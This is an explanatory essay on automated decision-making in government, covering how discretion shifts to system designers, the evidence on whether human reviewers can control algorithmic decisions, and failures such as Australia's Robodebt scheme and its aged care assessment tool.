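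In 1990, the Netherlands moved ordinary traffic offences from criminal to administrative law and set up a central collection agency, the CJIB. A camera now photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data and the CJIB's software sends out the fine. Exceeding the limit by 15 kilometres an hour costs a fixed amount, whatever the circumstances. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a traffic sign was missing might get a lower fine, but Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law ruled this out. A driver can appeal to the public prosecutor, who is then the first person to consider the case, but few drivers do. At first, the notice did not include the CJIB's telephone number.

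Parliament itself removed much of the discretion in 1986 and 1990, so computers were not the only cause. But politicians approved the new rules and the computer budgets one at a time, and Bovens and Zouridis found that there was never an explicit debate about the overall change.

Some of the lost discretion was not worth keeping. The deduction for sewing was discrimination, and a driver's chance of a warning depended on how he came across to one officer. Bovens and Zouridis accept that software removes this kind of favouritism, and in that respect they see the system-level bureaucracy as the high point of legal-rational authority. They cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much, so the screen-level stage may be the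 worst of the three.

### What the designers decide

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moves to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code. These people choose definitions, settle what vague terms mean and decide which databases to connect. Because these choices apply to every claimant, Bovens and Zouridis regard this work as a form of legislation. Their main question is who holds the designers politically accountable, since courts and appeal procedures deal with one case at a time.

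Suppose a benefits law gives single people a supplement and withdraws it from anyone who is "living together" with a partner. A caseworker could ask two people about their money, meals and plans. The software's designers have only the population register, which lists addresses, marriages and family ties. Their broadest option is to treat any two adults registered at one address as living together. They could narrow this by excluding close relatives, or by counting only two adults who are married to each other or have a child together. The table applies each definition to five invented households.

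| Household | Really living together as partners? | Any two adults at one address | Same, but no close relatives | Shared address plus marriage or child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor and Sam, an unmarried couple without children | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben and Mia, students who share a flat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rosa and her brother | No | Yes | No | No |
| Petra and Karl, divorced with a daughter; he sleeps in the spare room until he finds a flat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
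| Elif and Jan, a couple; he lives with her but is still registered at his mother's | Yes | No | No | No |

The broadest definition is right about one of the five households and would treat Jan as his mother's partner. The other two definitions are each right about two households, but they make different mistakes. If the designers only leave out relatives, Ben and Mia lose a supplement they are entitled to. If they require a marriage or a child, Ben and Mia keep it, but so do Noor and Sam, who should not have it. Counting how many people live in each kind of household would help, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worse to wrongly refuse a student or to wrongly pay a couple. In Simon's terms this is a value premise, and the population register cannot supply it. All three definitions are wrong about Petra and Karl and about Elif and Jan, because an address does not show where people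 sleep or why.

The question has one right answer in law, so the designers have no legal discretion here, and a court can rule that the agency's code is wrong. A Dutch administrative court did so in a case about student grants, rejecting the way the agency had coded the rules on travel expenses. But until somebody appeals, the designers' interpretation applies, and Mia may never suspect that the letter she received differs from the statute.

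Petra's case illustrates a second concern. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a decision can be arbitrary even if nobody is partial, because a rigid system ignores a difference that matters. Their suggested remedies include hardship clauses and public access to the decision trees.

### When agencies use each other's data

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the subject with two Dutch cases studied in 2015 and 2016. The first was child benefit. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, the software decided 77% of applications. Officials decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because data were missing on an international aspect of the case, such as a birth abroad. The amount later changes automatically,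 for instance when the child turns six or twelve, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask.

The second case was income tax. Employers' software calculates and reports wages, the tax authorities use these reports to pre-fill each return, and the taxpayer checks and signs it. The computer decided about 90% of the 11 million returns submitted each year. The figures are now old, but they show that two very large Dutch agencies had come close to the system-level stage well before language models existed.

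These decisions also feed into other decisions. The Social Insurance Bank informs another agency of each child benefit award, and that agency's computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. The tax assessment establishes a person's official income, which goes into a national database that other agencies use for their means tests.

Suppose Lena's employer reports her 2,000-euro bonus twice, and she signs her pre-filled tax return without noticing the error. Her official income is now 2,000 euros too high, so one agency cuts her housing benefit and another cuts her childcare benefit. Both agencies have applied their own rules correctly. Nobody at either agency determined Lena's income, and a clerk who wanted to help her would have to send her back to the tax office.

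Zouridis and colleagues explain why such an error is hard to undo. Agencies mostly reuse each other's data without checking it, and expect citizens to report mistakes. Sometimes the data only approximately match the legal term the agency needs. An agency often has to backdate a correction to the original error, which most of the systems handle badly. In the systems studied, the software stored each decision as a short code. Staff who withdrew a decision could not delete its code and could only add a note that the decision was wrong. A correction at the tax office may therefore be only the first of several that Lena needs. The decision rules were also hard to find. Both systems had grown over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process.

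By 2020, more people shared the designers' discretion. The CJIB had put a group of software developers in a separate building, where they devised small applications and improvements and periodically proposed them to management. Data analysts at the tax authorities looked for patterns in the files, and their work influenced which returns got a thorough check and which taxpayers went through a "green lane" with little scrutiny. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that every new application still formally needed approval from a manager or minister, but they think the developers steered much of the work anyway. They add that nobody had yet systematically studied how well democratic control worked.

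### Discretion that stays with officials

Some researchers have found more discretion among officials than this account suggests. Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) studied two Dutch cases and, according to Zouridis and colleagues, concluded that software conceals discretion rather than moving it elsewhere. Officials still interpreted rules and made choices, but their managers could no longer see them doing so. Managers and legal advisers used to learn how staff handled cases by talking to them, but once the software was in place, managers read reports from the system instead. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) point out in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* that, in the case on subsidies, these reports recorded what social workers had decided but not how much discretion they had used.

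Caseworkers can exercise discretion when they enter data. Suppose a claimant sometimes gets 100 euros from her sister, and the form has a field for monthly income. The caseworker decides whether an occasional gift counts and enters 900 or 1,000 euros. The software then calculates correctly from that figure, and the record doesn't show the caseworker's judgement. Zouridis and colleagues accept that staff can influence decisions in this way where they still enter the data. No official enters data for most Dutch child benefit applications, so Jorna and Wagenaar's finding mainly corrects the account of the screen-level office.

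De Boer and Raaphorst tested a related assumption with a survey of the Dutch food and product safety authority, which was introducing a system called INSPECT in 2018. Inspectors entered what they had seen, for instance in a restaurant kitchen, and the system produced a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. De Boer and Raaphorst expected that inspectors who used the system would feel they had less discretion and would therefore enforce the rules more strictly. They also expected these inspectors to explain less to businesses and to pay less attention to the views of others, such as fellow inspectors.

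De Boer and Raaphorst analysed answers from 549 inspectors, 82 of whom used INSPECT. Those 82 reported less discretion, but the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The correlation was −0.11, so use of the system accounts for about 1% of the variation in reported discretion. INSPECT users were slightly more legalistic, as expected. Contrary to expectation, they also took more account of other people's views, though again only at the 10% level, and were no less inclined to explain the rules. Perceived discretion explained none of these differences. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the system may have influenced inspectors directly, because they had to fit their observations into its categories.

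The survey is weak evidence against Bovens and Zouridis. It measured discretion with one question, about whether the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness, and inspectors could feel that way with or without the software. Inspectors were not assigned to INSPECT at random, so those who used it may have differed in other ways. The minister stopped the software's development a few months later because of high costs and poor project management. Above all, INSPECT supported inspectors who still visited businesses and made their own observations, so the survey cannot show what happens when software replaces the official. It does give a reason to doubt the simpler idea that officials become rule-followers because they feel less free.

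How much discretion an official keeps also depends on who may overrule the software. Goldsmith and Yang describe a Danish system that predicts long-term unemployment and suggests job programmes, which caseworkers may accept or reject. A Dutch inspector had to ask a supervisor before overruling the software. In Australian aged care, assessors must accept the funding result an assessment tool generates, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026).

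Goldsmith and Yang conclude that AI redistributes discretion between levels of government instead of simply removing or increasing it. Their paper is mostly conceptual, but this is a fair reading of the studies it cites. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that the shift can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. The student grants office fits that description well, because women no longer got less money, but nobody telephoned to ask how a student was doing.

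### Rules that require weighing interests

Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to spread mainly where the law consists of conditional rules, whose if-then form is easy to program. To code a goal rule, designers would have to decide how much each interest counts in cases they have not yet seen. The alternative is to replace the goal rule with a conditional one, as the tax office did with Tomas's hardship exemption.

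Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, depends on a goal rule under which the agency funds supports that are "reasonable and necessary". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists what the agency must consider, including value for money, whether the support works, what families can be expected to do, and the risk of harm to family relationships if the agency refuses.

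A woman who gets up several times a night to turn her disabled adult son in bed might ask for a paid carer two nights a week. A coded rule could check the son's age and the price of the carer, but it could not read the mother's letter and judge whether she is close to collapse. A language model could read the letter together with a therapist's report, take the statutory list of considerations as its instructions, and write a decision that discusses each one, without anyone having to set a weight for exhaustion. This removes much of the technical obstacle that Bovens and Zouridis had in mind, but it leaves open whether the model weighs the considerations well.

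Using the model also makes the discretion harder to locate. If the agency ran 1,000 such requests through it, a family's exhaustion would outweigh the cost in a certain share of them, but no official or designer would have chosen that share. It would depend on the wording of the instructions, how the supplier trained the model and which version the agency used, so it could change with the next version. With the "living together" rule, a journalist or a court could at least find the definition and ask who wrote it.

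There is still little evidence of public bodies using language models in this way. Goldsmith and Yang argue that generative AI can make officials' judgements better informed and easier to trace, because officials can question the model and refine its answers. But in the studies they cite, people verify or override the model's output, so people still make the decision. Kela's ban on machine learning in automated decisions and Finland's rule on case-by-case consideration also leave officials to weigh interests. New Zealand took a similar approach in May 2026, when its parliament passed a bill to extend automation in the welfare system. In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the New Zealand Government promises to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and adds that automated decision-making is not generative AI.

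Australia went further in the same month. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) records that on 14 May 2026 the government introduced a bill to amend the National Disability Insurance Scheme. According to Brennan and colleagues, the bill as introduced would let the head of the agency use computer programs even for decisions that involve exercising discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Statutes often require an official to form a state of mind by being "satisfied" of something. Australian statutes already contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer in 2024, but Brennan and colleagues knew of none that explicitly covered discretionary decisions. They recommended keeping such decisions with people, except where the discretion clearly benefits the person concerned. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance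 Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) discusses an amendment that would have prohibited automated decisions altogether.

The bill is now in force as Act No. 66, and the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) has a version dated 20 August 2026. The lower house had added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days in advance, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). abilityNEWS's *Parliament passed the NDIS changes. It hasn't resolved what these are* (2026) reports that the Senate made 63 amendments, but none that independents or disability advocates had wanted. The government's summary of the Senate changes lists none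 on automation, so the power to automate discretion has probably survived in some form.

The government describes the purpose of the new power more modestly, as letting the agency use computers for some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the agency processes about 660,000 claims a day and cannot verify each one before paying. But checking an invoice against a plan and a price list mostly means applying conditional rules, and it is not obvious why an agency would need a power to automate discretion to do this.

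## Can an official who reviews the software's output control the decision?

When people object to automated decisions, agencies often reply that an official has the final say. This is reassuring only if the official can change the outcome when the software is wrong. Suppose software proposes to stop a man's housing benefit because the population register lists a second adult at his address. Irene, a caseworker, has to confirm or reject the proposal. The man has written to say that the other adult was a lodger who left in March and never deregistered. To catch the mistake, Irene needs time to open the file, access to the letter, which the software doesn't use, and enough knowledge of the housing rules to see why the lodger matters. She also needs the authority to overrule the software, and must not be penalized for using it. If confirming takes one click but rejecting takes a written justification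 and a talk with her manager, she has a reason to confirm.

Giving officials enough time to review the software's proposals would by itself require many staff. To spend 15 minutes on each of 100,000 proposals a year, an agency would need about 17 officials working 1,500 hours each. An agency that automated to save staff will be tempted to assign only two, who would have less than two minutes for each proposal.

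Even a reviewer with enough time may follow the software despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. She may act on a wrong output, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. People also tend to reject good advice because it comes from a machine, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. This opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion.

### Green's case against human oversight

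*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials or judges keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

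Green argues that people have not shown that they can reliably control a decision by reviewing software's output. An official who approves everything can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion tend to use it in the wrong cases. In the experiments he cites, explanations of an algorithm's output often made people trust the algorithm more, even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Police officers in London who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

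An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. This is part of what makes reviewing its output difficult. Green thinks judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the person who operates it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and the detective was disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score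 in sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that may not change any decision is useless.

His point about blame holds even where review works well, because the people who choose and design a system influence its errors more than the people who operate it. He also says that an agency should improve an algorithm that needs many overrides or stop using it. This remedy is more debatable, because some errors come from facts that no register contains, such as the payments Tomas made to his neighbour, and better modelling would not remove them. The tax office would then have to stop using the software even for the 15,000 plain cases that it handles well.

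### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose software decides 100,000 cases and gets 5,000 wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them and corrects 30% of the errors, or 1,500 cases. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 95,000 correct decisions, or 1,900 cases. The number of errors rises from 5,000 to 5,400, even though she leaves 98% of the correct decisions unchanged.

| Errors by the software | Share of errors corrected | Share of correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
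|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30% | 2% | 5,400 |
| 5,000 | 30% | 1% | 4,450 |
| 5,000 | 45% | 2% | 4,650 |
| 20,000 | 30% | 2% | 15,600 |

The software makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so review helps only if the reviewer's rate of correcting errors is more than 19 times her rate of overturning correct decisions. She would have to catch more than 38% of the errors while still overturning 2% of the correct decisions, or overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions while still catching 30% of the errors. As the last row shows, the same reviewer would help a great deal if the software were worse. If the software were wrong in only 1% of cases, the ratio would have to be more than 99.

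The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of control. Green notes that some European guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the algorithm as a rubber stamp. The reviewer in the first row would easily pass that test because she overrides 3,400 decisions a year, but more than half of her overrides are mistakes.

Every error also has equal weight in the table. If she mostly corrects wrongful refusals of money for food, and the errors she adds are mostly small overpayments, the review may be worthwhile despite the 400 extra errors.

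### Experiments with risk scores

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use a risk score. They recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants in the United States and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. The researchers also showed a statistical model's estimates to 304 randomly chosen participants, while the other 250 saw only the profiles. The researchers knew what each defendant had done after release, so they could check the participants' estimates.

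Without the score, participants rated 17.7% of the defendants who did nothing wrong as likely violators. With it, they made this mistake 14.8% of the time. The score alone made it 10.1% of the time, so participants did better with the score than without it, but worse than if they had simply followed it. On average, they moved about 61% of the way from an unaided estimate to the model's. Participants who were more confident in their predictions did slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy had no relation to how accurate it was. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it influenced predictions about Black defendants about 26% more strongly than predictions about white defendants.

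Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested ways to make people better reviewers. In it, 1,156 participants predicted pretrial behaviour and 732 predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. Some saw an explanation of the model's score, some learned the true outcome after each case, and some had to commit to an estimate before they saw the score. Committing first gave the most accurate predictions in both settings. But in every arrangement, participants could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better.

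A score can also change what people are trying to achieve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a further experiment, in which participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk and granted 8.3% less government aid as a result. This matters most for goal rules, because a score that measures only one of the interests at stake can give that interest more weight without anybody deciding that it should have more.

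These participants were members of the public in simulated courts and lending offices, not agency officials. They also had hardly any information beyond what the model used. In *Disparate Interactions*, they saw the model's five facts about each defendant plus race and gender, and had no letter to read and nobody to telephone. This is a fair test of an official who checks a score against the data it came from, but a poor one of Irene's situation, because she also has the lodger letter.

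More recent evidence suggests that rejecting correct advice can be a larger problem than excessive trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the American military academy. The public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, and the cadets' background did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Caseworkers may behave differently, but if they behave similarly, training them only to distrust the software could lead them to overturn more correct decisions.

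### Advice that confirms what people already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments on automation bias and what they call selective adherence, following an algorithm's advice mainly when it confirms what one already believes. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance and evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. VU Amsterdam's *How does AI affect decision makers in the public sector?* summarises the project.

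In the first two experiments, ordinary citizens did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither this selective adherence nor automation bias.

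Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were wary because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had recently broken. That is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and civil servants may simply differ from other citizens. The experiments also provide only limited evidence about automation bias, because they compared a machine's advice with a human expert's. The machine's advice carried no extra weight, but people may still have relied too much on both.

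*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Such officers can stop a recommendation that strikes them as absurd, but they would also overrule a fair system when it contradicted their prejudices, so the system would not correct those prejudices.

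### Bail judges and the fear of blame

Courts are not agencies, but the evidence from American bail courts is discouraging because judges have many advantages that agency reviewers may lack, including legal training and secure authority to disagree. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and may override an algorithm's recommendation. The data come from one American city and start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

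If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done if released, so the researchers had to develop statistical methods to estimate it. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

Judges also seem to consider who will take the blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the recommendations changed decisions even where the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges were not just responding to better information. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if the defendant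 later offends.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants before trial barely changed.

A caseworker could easily face similar incentives. If she dismisses a fraud flag and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows that she dismissed it, but if she confirms a false flag, she can say that the system raised it. The right to overrule the software therefore gives her little control unless her managers treat reasonable overrides and reasonable confirmations the same way when they turn out badly.

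### Screeners who noticed that the score was wrong

The best evidence that review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the predicted risk that the child will end up in care is high enough, the case carries a "mandatory" label, and the worker can skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

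The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. The share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, but their investigations shifted towards cases with high scores. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those given the label by mistake. The difference was larger where the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others.

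After an investigation, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among families with scores in the same range, this led to services for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others. The call workers had therefore picked out families who needed help and whom the software had scored too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why this worked but give plausible reasons. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also made these decisions for years without a score. In Irene's terms, they had a letter and knew how to read it. A worker trained only after the tool arrived might not have that skill, like the insurer's new clerks, who never spent months learning the contract.

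The result is limited because most of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Workers still investigated more than half of the calls that carried the mandatory label by mistake, although some of those calls may have justified investigation for other reasons. The main comparison is with the score that the same model would have given with correct data, so it shows that people can catch a malfunction, which is easier than improving on a model that works as designed.

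*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. The evidence therefore does not support a general verdict on human review. Review is more likely to help where officials have relevant information that the software lacks, and an agency has to measure whether their overrides improve the results.

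### Australian assessors without an override

Assessors in Australian aged care have this kind of information but have lost their authority over the decision. They collect information about older people who need help and enter it in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which dates from July 2024 (Australian Department of Health, *New tool to improve aged care assessments*). Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm in the tool has determined the level of government-funded home support, and assessors cannot change the result. According to HelloCare (2026), early departmental guidance said assessors would be able to override the algorithm, but the department removed that option before the rollout.

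Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports assessors' complaints that the tool "handcuffs" their judgement. People asked for a review of 989 decisions in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. That is about 14 times as many a month, although part of the increase may come from more assessments or from publicity. Among the reviews for which Aged Care Guide gives outcomes, officials upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and 102 had no legal standing. Officials therefore changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is not the algorithm's overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. But the errors are clearly real, and officials told the Senate that nobody had tried out the final algorithm in live use before the rollout.

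*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister, Sam Rae, replied in February 2026 that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and does not replace it. This is true, but assessors control only the inputs, not the result. This arrangement also gives them an incentive to exaggerate. An assessor who is sure that a frail woman needs more help, but who cannot change the result, can still describe her as frailer than she is. The record would then hide the disagreement that the department most needs to know about.

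Accounts differ on the scope of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation, which began in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) describes an investigation into the use of the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman is examining complaints about the assessment system, not the algorithm. An investigator who examines only complaints could find that staff handled every one properly and still learn nothing about whether the algorithm classifies people correctly.

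By early July, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override, despite the government's opposition. The Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock had sponsored it, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. The bill would let a qualified assessor who believes the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority overturn the result. It must still pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that Rae has promised his own oversight mechanism, to be developed over the Australian winter, while the opposition insists that only legislation can guarantee human review.

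An override that can only raise a classification cannot leave anyone with a lower one than the algorithm gave them. An assessor who worries about blame will also find this kind easier to use. But it will cost money, and giving one person higher priority makes somebody else wait longer. About 100,000 people were waiting for an assessment, according to The Nationals' press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*.

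In *Senate Speech*, Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress quickly, who had asked for more support. In June 2026, the government introduced rules that gave everyone with the disease priority access to aged care. The rules do nothing for people with equally urgent conditions that are not listed.

### Who selects Universal Credit claims for review?

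In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Reviews to look for wrong payments of Universal Credit. The department set a target of 5,930 staff for these reviews, according to DWP (2025), and the programme now runs until 2031, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025). In 2026 the department confirmed that it is testing a machine learning model to help select claims for review. It says a member of staff will always decide the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

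Judging by the evidence from Allegheny County, this is a sensible stage for human review. Staff can ask the claimant for an explanation and documents that the model has never seen, then close the case if nothing is wrong.

But the assurance does not cover how claimants are selected for review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. In 1,000 reviews, about 790 claimants go through the process although their payments are correct. An official can clear them, but only after the review has taken their time and caused them worry. A good model could reduce this burden. If it doubled the success rate to 42%, the department could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews. Those reviews might still be distributed unfairly. The Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and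 claimants from abroad.

Reviewers are badly placed to notice if the model selects claims unfairly, because they see selected claims one at a time and never see the ones it passed over. To find out, somebody has to compare the two groups, ideally using a random sample of claims that staff review regardless of their score.

Outsiders cannot easily do this, because the department keeps some of the selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system from fraud. It has taken a similar position on an older model, used since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for advance payments. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the chair of the parliamentary spending watchdog cited that model as an example of why departments need to be open about machine learning. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, asked whether the older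 model uses nationality or ethnic origin as a risk factor. The department agreed to discuss this, but the information was classified, so the IMA could not publish the details.

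## How do automated systems harm people when they are wrong?

If an automated system wrongly flags someone, the harm is limited when the flag only leads an official to ask questions and close the case. In the worst known failures, agencies instead concluded from a mismatch in their records that someone owed money, had committed fraud or was not poor enough to qualify for help.

These failures followed a similar pattern. The legal test was hard to check, so the agency used a proxy that was already in a database. When the proxy differed from what a person had declared, the agency treated the difference as proof against the person, who then had to disprove it, often with papers from years before. The software applied the same proxy to everyone, so the mistake affected thousands of people before anyone corrected it. Appeals took months or years, or only repeated the same check.

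An agency can interrupt this sequence at any point. A crude proxy does little harm if someone phones the claimant before sending a bill, and a wrongful bill does less harm if an appeal body can cancel it within a week.

Cases from Australia, Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa illustrate the sequence. They are well known because they went so badly, so they can show how such failures happen but not how often. A system that works is unlikely to prompt a public inquiry, and so is one that underpays 100,000 people by two euros a month. Offices without software also refuse people wrongly, but usually one at a time and without a class action. To estimate how common these failures are, researchers would have to take random samples of automated decisions and officials' decisions and decide each case again by hand.

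### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held income figures for longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the scheme spread this income evenly over the period (income averaging) and compared the result with what the person had reported.

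In a hypothetical case, a fruit picker named Joel earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. He claims benefit only for the fortnights without work, and correctly reports that he earned nothing in them. The tax office has only his annual income of A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 is A$900 over the limit, so the software calculates that Joel was overpaid A$450 in each workless fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,850 that he does not owe.

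If Joel had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method is accurate for people in steady work but fails for people who move in and out of work, and they are the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

Once the software found a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it. If she did not send enough information, the department decided that she owed the money. The scheme covered years as far back as the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job she had left five years earlier. The government collected the debts by cutting later benefit payments, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts.

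The Federal Court of Australia puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had received too much benefit, but a debt could still be unlawful because of how the department calculated it. The 2026 settlement has a separate category for people whose properly recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had taken. The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts staff had calculated from income details those people had supplied in reply to a letter.

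Recipients could appeal, and some won, but a successful appeal cancelled only one person's debt. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it for other recipients.

Six recipients brought a class action, and the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of about A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government had already decided in 2020 to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging, according to the July 2023 report of the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

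The inquiry also uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court therefore set aside the first settlement and approved another, under which the government pays up to A$548.5 million on top of the original sum, including up to A$475 million in compensation.

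Under the Robodebt settlement, people whose money the government wrongly took can choose a quick payment of A$1,750 or an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last payments are due by July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

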